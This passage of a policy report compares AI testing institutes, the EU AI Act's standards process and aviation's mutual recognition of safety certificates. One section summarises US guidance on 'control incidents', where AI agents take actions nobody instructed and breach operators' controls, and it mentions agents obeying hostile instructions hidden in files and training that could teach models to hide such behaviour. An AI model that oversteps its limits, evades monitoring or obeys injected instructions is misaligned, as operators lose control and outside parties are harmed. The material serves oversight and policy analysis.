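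CAISI also had little say when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that month. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities involved, and his staff appear to have tested a model a few days before Anthropic had to take it offline. Transformer concluded that the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president and that the evaluations had little effect on it. If that is right, CAISI had access and competent staff but no dependable way to get its findings to the decision-makers.

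### Guidance on agents that go astray

The centre has continued to write guidance. On 16 October 2026, it joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. Earlier that year, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing. The guidance is mainly for organisations that work with highly capable agents before release, often with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

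It introduces the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed it to take and so breaks the operator's rules, controls or security measures. According to National Law Review, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

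Much of the advice rests on the assumption that agents will find any gap in their controls. Operators should limit what an agent can reach, watch the network as well as the model's reasoning, and keep the monitoring logs where the agent can't alter them. Senior managers should accept the risk before a training run starts. After an incident, operators should shut down the agents involved, preserve the evidence and have people check the key facts. Before restarting, they should test whether the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. If the incident happened during training, the fix must not teach the model to hide such behaviour better.

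The agencies also ask companies to tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and to report incidents and near-misses voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA. If companies send these reports, they could give the centre evidence that no laboratory test would produce.

The work involved people outside government. Members of a NIST consortium commented on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov, and more than 400 people took part in a related workshop. NIST has since announced plans to revise its main guidance on responding to computer incidents to cover AI, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported in November. Before the publication halt, CAISI had also consulted on draft practices for automated benchmark testing, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

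The October practices have drawn criticism. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a December 2026 article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, points out that about half of roughly 30 incidents disclosed by four developers reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, so the guidance was not written for them. Mitiga sells security services, which gives the executive a reason to want wider guidance, and the practices require more notice to victims than he suggests. But he is right that they contain little about what a hospital should do after an agent has entered its records.

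His other complaint matters more for international comparison. Under the American definition, an agent that obeys a hostile instruction hidden in a file is following instructions, so this isn't a control incident. In the Network's fraud tests, an agent that obeyed such an instruction failed. Both choices are reasonable, because the Network was testing whether outsiders could trick an agent, while the American agencies wanted to track agents that depart from their orders without being tricked. But if Britain counted both kinds of case as incidents and the United States counted only one, their totals would differ even if the same events had occurred in both countries.

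The document belongs with the management-process standards. It is good evidence that the centre can still bring agencies and companies together to write public guidance. It provides much less evidence about the quality of the centre's model tests, which need different skills and which outsiders can no longer read.

### Closeness to the executive

In the same November report, the Associated Press said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The claim is plausible but not well established, and the Associated Press did not explain what the informal reporting involves.

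Some people think the centre would benefit from being closer to the president, which might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The export restrictions support their argument, since the people who decided them had influence with the president and CAISI did not. Power over AI policy has also moved further towards the White House. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force, a group of senior officials set up in October, answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, has said the government should be able to check companies' safety claims for itself. A testing centre in direct contact with such a group could be very useful to it.

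Critics fear that officials will change or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, added that treating model safety as a matter of national security favours secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The events of 2026 partly support these worries, though the pressure has not always favoured companies. If the feud with Anthropic did contribute to Burns's removal, findings could depend on which company the White House favours at the time. A foreign government would have to allow for bias for or against a company.

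AISI is also close to its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and Beaumont came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The government presents AISI's work partly in commercial terms. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the security package, which includes AISI's new funding, will give investors confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI. A minister who hopes to attract AI companies could find an unfavourable test result inconvenient.

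Closeness to political leaders alone doesn't make other governments discount an institute's findings. AISI kept publishing detailed results while its leaders had access to Downing Street, so foreign experts could judge the work. At the American centre, a White House official halted publication before the informal reporting began. In the American case, more influence at home may well come with less credibility abroad, because American officials can question the testers in private and foreign officials mostly cannot. A formal arrangement with published terms would be easier to defend than an informal one, because outsiders would at least know whether the White House could see results early, delay them or change them.

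Industry also has influence over both institutes, mainly because companies can refuse access. OpenAI has lobbied for the American centre to have more money and responsibility, and the British trade association techUK asked for more funding for AISI. Companies may support the institutes because they value competent testing, or because they prefer it to regulation. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes*, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide Britain's new biosecurity initiative with up to £200 million in model credits and access. That initiative is separate from AISI, but it gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models AISI tests.

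### What a foreign government can check

A foreign government can check a fair amount of AISI's work. It can read the methods, see whether the conclusions go beyond the results, and compare the findings with what developers admit in their own documents. If AISI gave it access to The Last Ones, it could also run a stricter check. Its experts could test Claude Opus 4.6, which is available to customers, and see whether they also got an average of about 16 steps. If they got 15 or 17, they would have more reason to trust AISI's findings on Mythos Preview, which they could not test themselves. A result of 8 would mean that one of the two teams had set up the test badly or got much less out of the model than the other.

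Published scores would not show dropped tests or delayed warnings. To find out about these, a government would have to ask for the terms of the access agreements or send its own staff to work alongside AISI's.

The American centre's recent testing is much harder to check. NIST's announcement counts more than 40 evaluations but does not list them or give their findings. Classified results may be excellent, but most governments will never see them. The administration also finished its voluntary testing framework by early August without saying publicly what was in it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite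 a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

Close allies may learn more in private, and AISI has a memorandum of understanding with the centre on sharing research and model testing. Other governments could ask for less than full results. The centre could tell them which model it had tested, when, for what kind of risk and with which safeguards off, while withholding the dangerous details. It could also run a public benchmark on an open model and publish the logs, so foreign institutes could compare their methods with its own. Neither step would reveal anything about an unreleased American model.

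The United States has its own reasons to disclose more. In August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. They warned that companies and governments abroad might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off access.

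## The European Union: standards with legal force

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows an approved standard improves its legal position, whereas an AISI finding that a model can take over a company's network has no automatic legal effect. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models.

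High-risk AI systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid. Their providers can rely on harmonised standards as they are published. General-purpose models, which include frontier AI, have no harmonised standards yet. The European Commission's AI Office, which takes part in the Network, supervises the developers of these models and uses a voluntary code of practice in the meantime.

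### From a request to a legal presumption

A harmonised standard begins with a formal request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two private European bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, made up of experts from industry, universities and civil society, drafts the text. Once CEN and CENELEC have published the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities must then presume that a product which conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that this puts the burden of proof on the authorities. The standard is still voluntary, but a company that does not follow it has to show by other means that it obeys the law.

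Only one requirement had gone through the whole sequence by late October 2026. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and documenting a product and monitoring it after sale. The European Commission first asked for a standard on this in May 2023, before the Act was law. It renewed the request two years later in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Each standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any requirements it leaves out.

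The draft quality management standard went out to national members for comment in late 2025, and CEN and CENELEC published the final version, EN 18286, in July 2026. The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It writes procedures for testing each new version and investigating complaints, and checks them against the clauses of EN 18286. For this type of product, the Act lets the company assess conformity itself. An authority that later doubts the procedures has to show where they fall short. Article 15 separately covers how accurately the software ranks people, and the standard for that is not finished.

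The legal benefit may be weaker for quality management than for other subjects. In its 2025 request, the Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) nevertheless presents the standard as a clearer way to show conformity with Article 17. In practice it probably is, because an authority would struggle to fault a company for following a text the Commission had approved.

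The Act also has a fallback, called common specifications, which the Commission writes itself. It may do this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, and no suitable standard is likely to appear within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption, but a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. They give EU governments more control over the content but lose some of the technical expertise of a standards committee.

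### Late standards and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). EN 18286 appeared more than a year after the original deadline, and the other standards were still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the standard on risk management, arguably the most important, had only reached the comment stage in May 2026.

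One cause was disagreement within the committees. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, says that experts often struggled to agree on which new standards were needed and what they should cover.

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, when companies would have had almost no standards to follow. In July the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of that law, gives the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they moved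 from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. These dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the remaining standards are late again.

CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up their work in October 2025, when they decided to skip the final vote on a standard if national members responded positively to the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says that comments on such a draft will be dealt with in the standard's next version. A flaw that a commenter pointed out could therefore remain in a standard with legal force until then.

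Some critics object to the whole arrangement because private bodies fill in the detail of duties that protect fundamental rights. PYMNTS's *Governing AI Through Standards* (2025) summarises an argument that this raises serious concerns about legitimacy, including who takes part in the drafting and how open the process is. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission on both points. The Commission has some control because it reviews each text before citing it and its officials observe the drafting meetings. But a large software company can send staff to three years of committee meetings much more easily than a charity for disabled jobseekers can.

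### General-purpose models and the AI Office

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Developers can instead sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity.

The Act's basic duties for these models concern technical documentation and copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier ones, must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act describes these duties only in broad terms, and the code supplies the detail. For example, it requires outside evaluation of a model unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception could apply often while qualified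 evaluators are scarce. If a public body accredited evaluators, it would be harder for developers to claim that none were available.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now has enforcement powers that AISI lacks. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents and require access to a model so that it or independent experts can evaluate it. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

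There is no clear public evidence yet that the Office has used its new powers. It will need skilled testers to use them well, because a legal right to a model's weights doesn't help an authority that can't evaluate the model.

The European Commission has continued to publish guidance. Its October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets the part of the code on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. They must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Like EN 18286, these requirements mostly concern management processes.

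### Where international standards fall short

CEN and CENELEC could have saved time by adopting an existing international text. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, European standards can refer to international standards or adopt them in full, and the Commission says it prefers to build on international standards where it can. The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 had been available since 2023. Among other things, it calls for assessments of an AI system's impact and for controls on how a company designs, develops and uses AI.

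The Commission decided that the standard's goals and definitions did not fit the quality management system that the Act requires. The Joint Research Centre brief, which gives its authors' own views, explains the problem more fully. International AI standards tend to address risks to the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act addresses risks to individuals' health, safety and rights. The standards also focus on the organisation, while the Act regulates the product.

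The company might discover that its hiring software ranks applicants over 55 slightly too low. This may be a small risk to the company, because few rejected applicants will find out and fewer will sue. The company could record the risk, accept it and still have a well-run management system. To the applicants, however, it is still discrimination. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require the company to ignore this harm, and its impact assessments may well reveal it. But an authority that enforces the Act needs a standard that bases the company's obligations on the harm to applicants.

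The brief was less critical of international work on other subjects. It said that an upcoming ISO/IEC text could be a solid foundation for the transparency standard, that existing ISO documents offered a basis for conformity assessment, and that even ISO/IEC 42001 had clauses worth reusing.

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also limit how far the EU can depart from international standards. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health or safety. A parallel code applies to bodies that write voluntary standards. The EU lost a case under this agreement in 2002. It had allowed only one species of fish to be sold as sardines, although an international food standard allowed other species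 to be sold under that name with a suitable label. Peru, which exported one of those species, persuaded the WTO's judges that the international standard would have protected consumers well enough.

The EU would have a better defence for EN 18286, because it can point to a specific mismatch between the aims of ISO/IEC 42001 and those of the Act. A challenger would also have to show that the agreement, which concerns trade in goods, applies to software offered as an online service. The EU would find it harder to defend a transparency standard that CEN and CENELEC wrote themselves after a suitable international one had appeared.

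### Matching frameworks with a crosswalk

Countries can also reduce duplication without adopting the same standard. A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. In 2023 Singapore's digital regulator and NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The NIST framework is a voluntary guide that groups its advice under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. In 2024 Japan and the United States began similar work on Japan's guidelines for business.

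If a company using AI Verify has recorded who may override its system, it can use the table to find the American guidance on human oversight and reuse the record. Neither government had to change its framework or wait for an international committee. Crosswalks are therefore quick and cheap to produce, and they are useful for small firms that sell in several countries.

Two requirements matched in a crosswalk may not be equally strict. One framework may require a written policy on human oversight, while the other requires a test of whether staff notice the system's mistakes. A crosswalk also doesn't show whether anyone competent has checked the company's claims, so it gives a foreign authority little reason to accept them. The annex to a harmonised standard is a similar table, but it has legal weight because the Commission has reviewed the standard and decided that following it satisfies the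 law.

### Duties that recur across jurisdictions

Rules for frontier developers already have a good deal in common. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank that runs to June 2026, covers nine frameworks. Six are bills from American states, including one that California's governor vetoed. The others are the safety chapter of the EU code, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine include four duties:

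- write and apply a safety framework that sets out risks, safeguards and security measures
- publish it, if necessary with sensitive parts removed
- assess the risks of each model
- take measures to reduce those risks.

Most of them also require developers to secure their models against theft and to protect whistleblowers. However, the sample contains no law from Asia, Africa or Latin America, so it is evidence of agreement only among the EU, several American states and some large companies.

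The rules differ more on which models they cover and on how developers must check and report problems. The EU and American thresholds are based on the number of calculations used to train a model.

| | EU Act and code | California (S.B. 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the full duties | From 10²⁵ calculations, or any model the AI Office designates | Over 10²⁶, if the developer's annual revenue is at least $500 million | Same as California |
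| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Developer discloses whether it used one | Same as California |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |

According to CSIS, public estimates in May 2026 put three models above 10²⁶ calculations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's full duties would therefore apply to about eighteen models, and the two state laws to three at most. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers don't disclose how much computation they use. The EU also counts more kinds of harm, including violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to one person. The American bills concentrate on catastrophes, with thresholds of 50 or 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage.

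A developer could write one safety framework and use most of it in the EU, California and New York. But the authorities could not simply accept one another's conclusions, because a developer might satisfy California without considering large-scale manipulation, which the EU code treats as a systemic risk. Even under the duties common to all three, each company decides how much risk is acceptable.

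### Setting the rules or dividing the market

Supporters of the EU's approach hope other countries will follow it. The Commission says harmonised standards will position the EU to set global benchmarks. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the "Brussels effect", in which companies that want to sell in Europe often find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere, and other governments may then copy the rules.

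The evidence that Europe led on frontier AI rules is weak. CSIS notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order came before the final AI Act and influenced its threshold for frontier models. After that, the American and European rules developed together, often with the same people involved. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported California's vetoed bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code. CSIS also cites Oxford research finding that companies' own safety frameworks already matched much of the code. This could mean that Europe influenced the companies, but it could equally mean that the code recorded what they were already doing.

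Harmonised standards for high-risk systems may spread further outside the EU. CEN and CENELEC members, which include Britain and other non-EU countries, must adopt European standards unchanged as national standards. CEN could also pass a standard to ISO under the Vienna Agreement. But Europe has lost some of its lead through delays, because companies could get certified to ISO/IEC 42001 for more than two years before EN 18286 appeared. They now have less reason to use the European standard where it isn't required.

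Business groups worry about the opposite problem. ICC warns that separate European standards may fragment markets or create technical requirements that differ slightly from overlapping international ones. It wants regional standards to be identical to international ones wherever possible. A second set of procedures for Europe adds costs for a company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But a common European standard saves companies from having to meet different national standards in 27 countries.

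The criticism that Europe is fragmenting standards is therefore strongest where it departs from a suitable international text without a good reason. It is weaker for quality management, where adopting the international standard unchanged would have left out part of what the Act is meant to protect. ICC's preferred solution would also take time, because ISO and IEC would have to agree on a text that gave individuals' rights the same priority as the Act does.

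The Act allows one form of cooperation that does not require countries to share the same laws. Under Article 39, testing and certification bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU may assess products for the European market if they meet equivalent requirements. A Canadian or Japanese body could then certify a high-risk system against a European standard. This would not help with products that companies assess themselves, such as most hiring software, or with frontier models, because there is no harmonised standard to certify those models against.

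## Civil aviation: accepting another country's certificates

Civil aviation has the widest working system for accepting other countries' safety certificates. When a Kenyan airliner lands in London, British officials rely on Kenya's regulator, which licensed the pilots and declared the aircraft fit to fly, rather than first testing the engines or examining the pilots themselves. The legal basis is a convention that governments signed in Chicago in 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states.

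### A duty with a condition

ICAO adopts minimum standards on subjects such as pilot licences, maintenance and accident investigation. It does not certify anyone itself. National authorities write the standards into their own rules, then license pilots and approve aircraft.

Article 33 of the convention obliges every state to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by the country where an aircraft is registered. The duty applies only if that country's requirements are "equal or above the minimum standards", a phrase that South Africa's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence* quotes from the article. Suppose the international minimum is a medical examination for pilots every 12 months, and one country requires one every six months. That country must still accept foreign pilots who are examined once a year. ICAO later added a similar standard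 for the certificates that allow airlines to operate.

Under Article 38, a state that does not follow a standard must tell ICAO how its practice differs. Other states may then refuse entry to aircraft or crews that fall short of the standard. This lets countries stay in the system without identical rules, provided they declare the differences honestly and completely. In its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, ICAO found that just over 60% of audited states had an effective way of identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them. About 80% had trouble identifying the significant differences and publishing them in the manual that foreign pilots and airlines use. ICAO attributes these problems partly to a shortage of trained staff and the complexity of its own standards.

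### Checking the regulators

Accidents increased in the late 1980s and 1990s, and in 1999 ICAO began auditing how well its members oversee aviation safety. It had audited 187 of them by the end of 2024.

The auditors work through a list of standard questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. Each belongs to one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. It also belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of oversight, which are:

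- aviation law
- detailed regulations
- a functioning authority
- qualified staff
- technical guidance
- licensing and certification
- continuing surveillance
- the resolution of safety problems.

If a country can't produce enough evidence that it complies, the auditors mark the question "not satisfactory". They leave out questions that don't apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country without manufacturers. The score is the number of questions marked satisfactory divided by the number that apply. A country that satisfies the auditors on 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70%. If it trains more inspectors and ICAO accepts its evidence on another 35 questions, the score rises to 75%.

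Every question counts equally, so a country can raise its overall score by improving its legislation while its inspections stay weak. ICAO also calculates one score for the questions that matter most to operational safety and another for the last three elements, which cover what an authority does in practice.

These separate scores are useful because states are generally better at writing rules than at applying them. The overall world average was 68.7% in 2024, up from 62.5% ten years earlier. The average was 78.3% for aviation law but only 57.1% for resolving safety problems. In western and central Africa, those two averages were 82.6% and 35.7%. Staffing is part of the reason. About 45% of states do not ensure that their authorities can attract and keep enough qualified people, who can often earn more in the industry they would inspect. AI safety institutes have the same difficulty recruiting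 and keeping staff.

Good scores do not always last. In repeat audits over the past decade, 50 results went up by an average of 21 points and 39 went down by an average of 15, so a government that relied on an old score could be badly wrong about a partner. ICAO argues that the audits contributed to the long fall in fatal accidents, and they probably did. But ICAO compares actual accidents with a projection from earlier accident rates, and this method can't separate the effect of audits from that of better aircraft.

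The audits show governments which authorities are weak, but ICAO cannot stop those countries' airlines from flying abroad. The United States can restrict them in its own market. Its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rates foreign authorities against the same eight elements, as it explains in *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. The rating applies to a country rather than to its individual airlines. One proposal for AI adapts this idea and would certify whole jurisdictions. Authorities in Category 1 meet ICAO standards, and those in Category 2 don't. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight codes (codesharing).

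In October 2018, the FAA reassessed Costa Rica, which had been in Category 1 since 1996. It discussed the results with the Costa Rican authority the following February and then downgraded the country. Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rican airlines could continue their existing services but not start new ones. Mexico's downgrade in May 2021 affected a much bigger market. Delta had to take its code off flights operated by its partner Aeromexico, and Mexican airlines could not add US routes for more than two years, while US airlines could still expand in Mexico. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists both countries in Category 1 again, and Bangladesh and a group of eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

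The penalty falls on airlines that may be safe, which is unfair to them but gives them a strong reason to press their government to hire inspectors and fix its procedures. Since 2022 the pressure has begun earlier. Once the FAA notifies an authority of its concerns, it freezes that country's services and codeshares at their current level and stops accepting the authority's approvals under any bilateral agreement, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*.

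A government whose own airlines compete with the ones it restricts has a conflict of interest. Using ICAO's standards limits the risk of bias, because a downgraded country can compare the American findings with its own ICAO audit. Few countries could copy the American programme, since it works only if foreign airlines badly want access to the country's market.

### Approving a design in two places

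Article 33 allows a foreign aircraft into a country, but it does not cover whether a local airline may buy that model and register it at home. For this, the model needs a type certificate, an authority's approval of its design. The manufacturer and the authority agree on which requirements apply and how to show that the design meets them. The manufacturer supplies tests and analyses, and the authority or people acting for it decide whether they are good enough. The authority where the manufacturer is based normally leads, and the importing country's authority "validates" the result by issuing its own certificate.

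If every importer repeated the whole process, a new airliner would go through the same tests dozens of times. The United States and the European Union avoid most of this through an agreement between the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Each gives the other's certifications the same validity as its own. FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sets out three routes, depending on how much is new:

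| Route | Typical use | What the importing authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Most repairs and minor design changes | Nothing; it issues no certificate of its own |
| Streamlined validation | More substantial changes that use familiar methods | Issues a certificate within 15 working days for a design change, or 20 for a new type, with no technical review |
| Technical validation | New airliners, new technology, new uses of existing technology | May examine the points that are new or that concern it most |

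EASA publishes a list of subjects it wants to examine in large American aircraft. The December 2025 revision of its *Large Aeroplanes Safety Emphasis Items list* added multicore processors, for example. An American company that changed a flight computer to use one should therefore expect questions from European engineers, whereas EASA would probably approve a routine cabin change based on the FAA's review.

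The lead authority decides which route a project takes. If the importing authority disagrees, it must still follow that route and can raise the matter only in a later audit. This shows a good deal of trust. To maintain it, the two agencies check samples of each other's approvals and can send observers to each other's internal audits. Each must tell the other about significant changes to its laws, its organisation or the work it delegates to industry. They also record the hours they spend on technical validation, which they aim to reduce.

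When the FAA and EASA disagree about what a rule means, the authority that wrote it has the final say, so the two don't need identical rules. American engineers can check a design against a European requirement and recommend that EASA accept it, and EASA gives their recommendation the same weight as one from its own staff.

But the sorting depends on someone noticing what is new. If the manufacturer describes a feature as familiar and the lead authority doesn't know enough to object, the importing authority may never look at it.

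### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017, the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX, an update of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had new engines and a software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor had activated MCAS.

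After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told pilots how to respond, and other authorities generally followed its lead. After the second, they acted before the FAA did. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and EASA followed on 12 March, while the FAA's acting head said that its review gave no basis for a grounding. Canada acted on the morning of 13 March, citing new satellite data, and the FAA grounded the aircraft a few hours later. During those two days the FAA still considered the aircraft airworthy, but EASA closed European airspace to it.

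The FAA then invited foreign authorities to examine how it had certified the aircraft. Besides its chair, the panel had 28 members from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU. It spent two weeks reviewing certification documents held by Boeing. Its findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

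Much of the review concerned delegation. American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. The FAA first let Boeing accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and delegated more as work progressed. It initially kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated those too. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's unit for delegated work had about 1,500 people.

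The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. These employees had to try to resolve problems inside the company before taking them to FAA engineers. The panel did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use.

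Boeing also changed MCAS during development, extending it from certain high-speed manoeuvres to low speeds after flight tests. The safety assessment only went up to the third version of the software requirements, which predated the extension, but the FAA certified the fifth. Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The panel thought the differences were important enough that Boeing should have pointed them out clearly to the FAA. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA specialists who assessed training were not fully aware of it.

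The requirement for MCAS was precise, but the calculation used to meet it was doubtful. The probability of a failure classed as "hazardous" could be no more than one in 10 million. The assessment multiplied the probability of a system failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, so the system could fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still meet the target. The panel said this wasn't the standard industry approach, and that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests.

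The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed its process for updated designs, but that the process dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes. Its chair, Christopher Hart, warned in his covering letter that complying with every applicable standard does not necessarily ensure safety when complex systems interact in unforeseen ways, a warning that applies equally to AI standards.

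### How other regulators approved its return

The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft on 18 November 2020. The new software compared readings from two sensors, and MCAS could no longer push the nose down repeatedly in response to the same fault. Before the crashes, most authorities would probably have followed the FAA within weeks. Brazil still did so, but several others did their own reviews first.

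EASA had told the FAA in 2019 that it would not delegate approval of Boeing's design changes to the FAA. It also insisted on a wider review of the design, a satisfactory explanation of both accidents and adequate training for pilots. Its test pilots flew the aircraft in September 2020, and it approved the aircraft on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Unlike the FAA, it let pilots switch off a false stall warning that shakes the control column, because the shaking could distract them in an emergency, and it temporarily banned autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Canada also ran its own flight tests, and cleared the aircraft nine days before EASA with a similar procedure for the false warning.

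China took much longer. Its authority accepted the design changes in December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. Relations between the two governments were poor by then, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay was due to safety concerns.

AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the joint review as a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. But the other authorities still recognised American certificates. American pilots' licences remained valid abroad, and EASA continued to accept routine FAA approvals of repairs and minor changes. The authorities withdrew their trust from one aircraft and examined other new Boeing designs more closely. The FAA and EASA kept the principle of equal validity in the procedures that took effect in November 2023. At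 a conference in June 2025, American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators discussed a "roadmap to acceptance of each other's certificates", according to EASA (2025).

EASA and Canada could respond this way because they had kept their own engineers and test pilots even while relying on the FAA for years. They could also refuse to approve the aircraft, which gave Boeing a strong reason to answer their questions. Countries without such expertise could only choose whose review to follow. An AI institute without its own testing team would be in the same position.

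### What AI institutes have and lack

Anthropic has proposed aviation-style oversight of frontier AI in the United States. Recognition between countries, however, depends on several conditions that aviation took decades to establish.

Aviation authorities have requirements they can measure. Engineers argue about how to calculate a failure rate, but they have an agreed target for it to meet. AI institutes share some advice on methods but have no such target, and frontier models are harder than aircraft to test against a fixed requirement.

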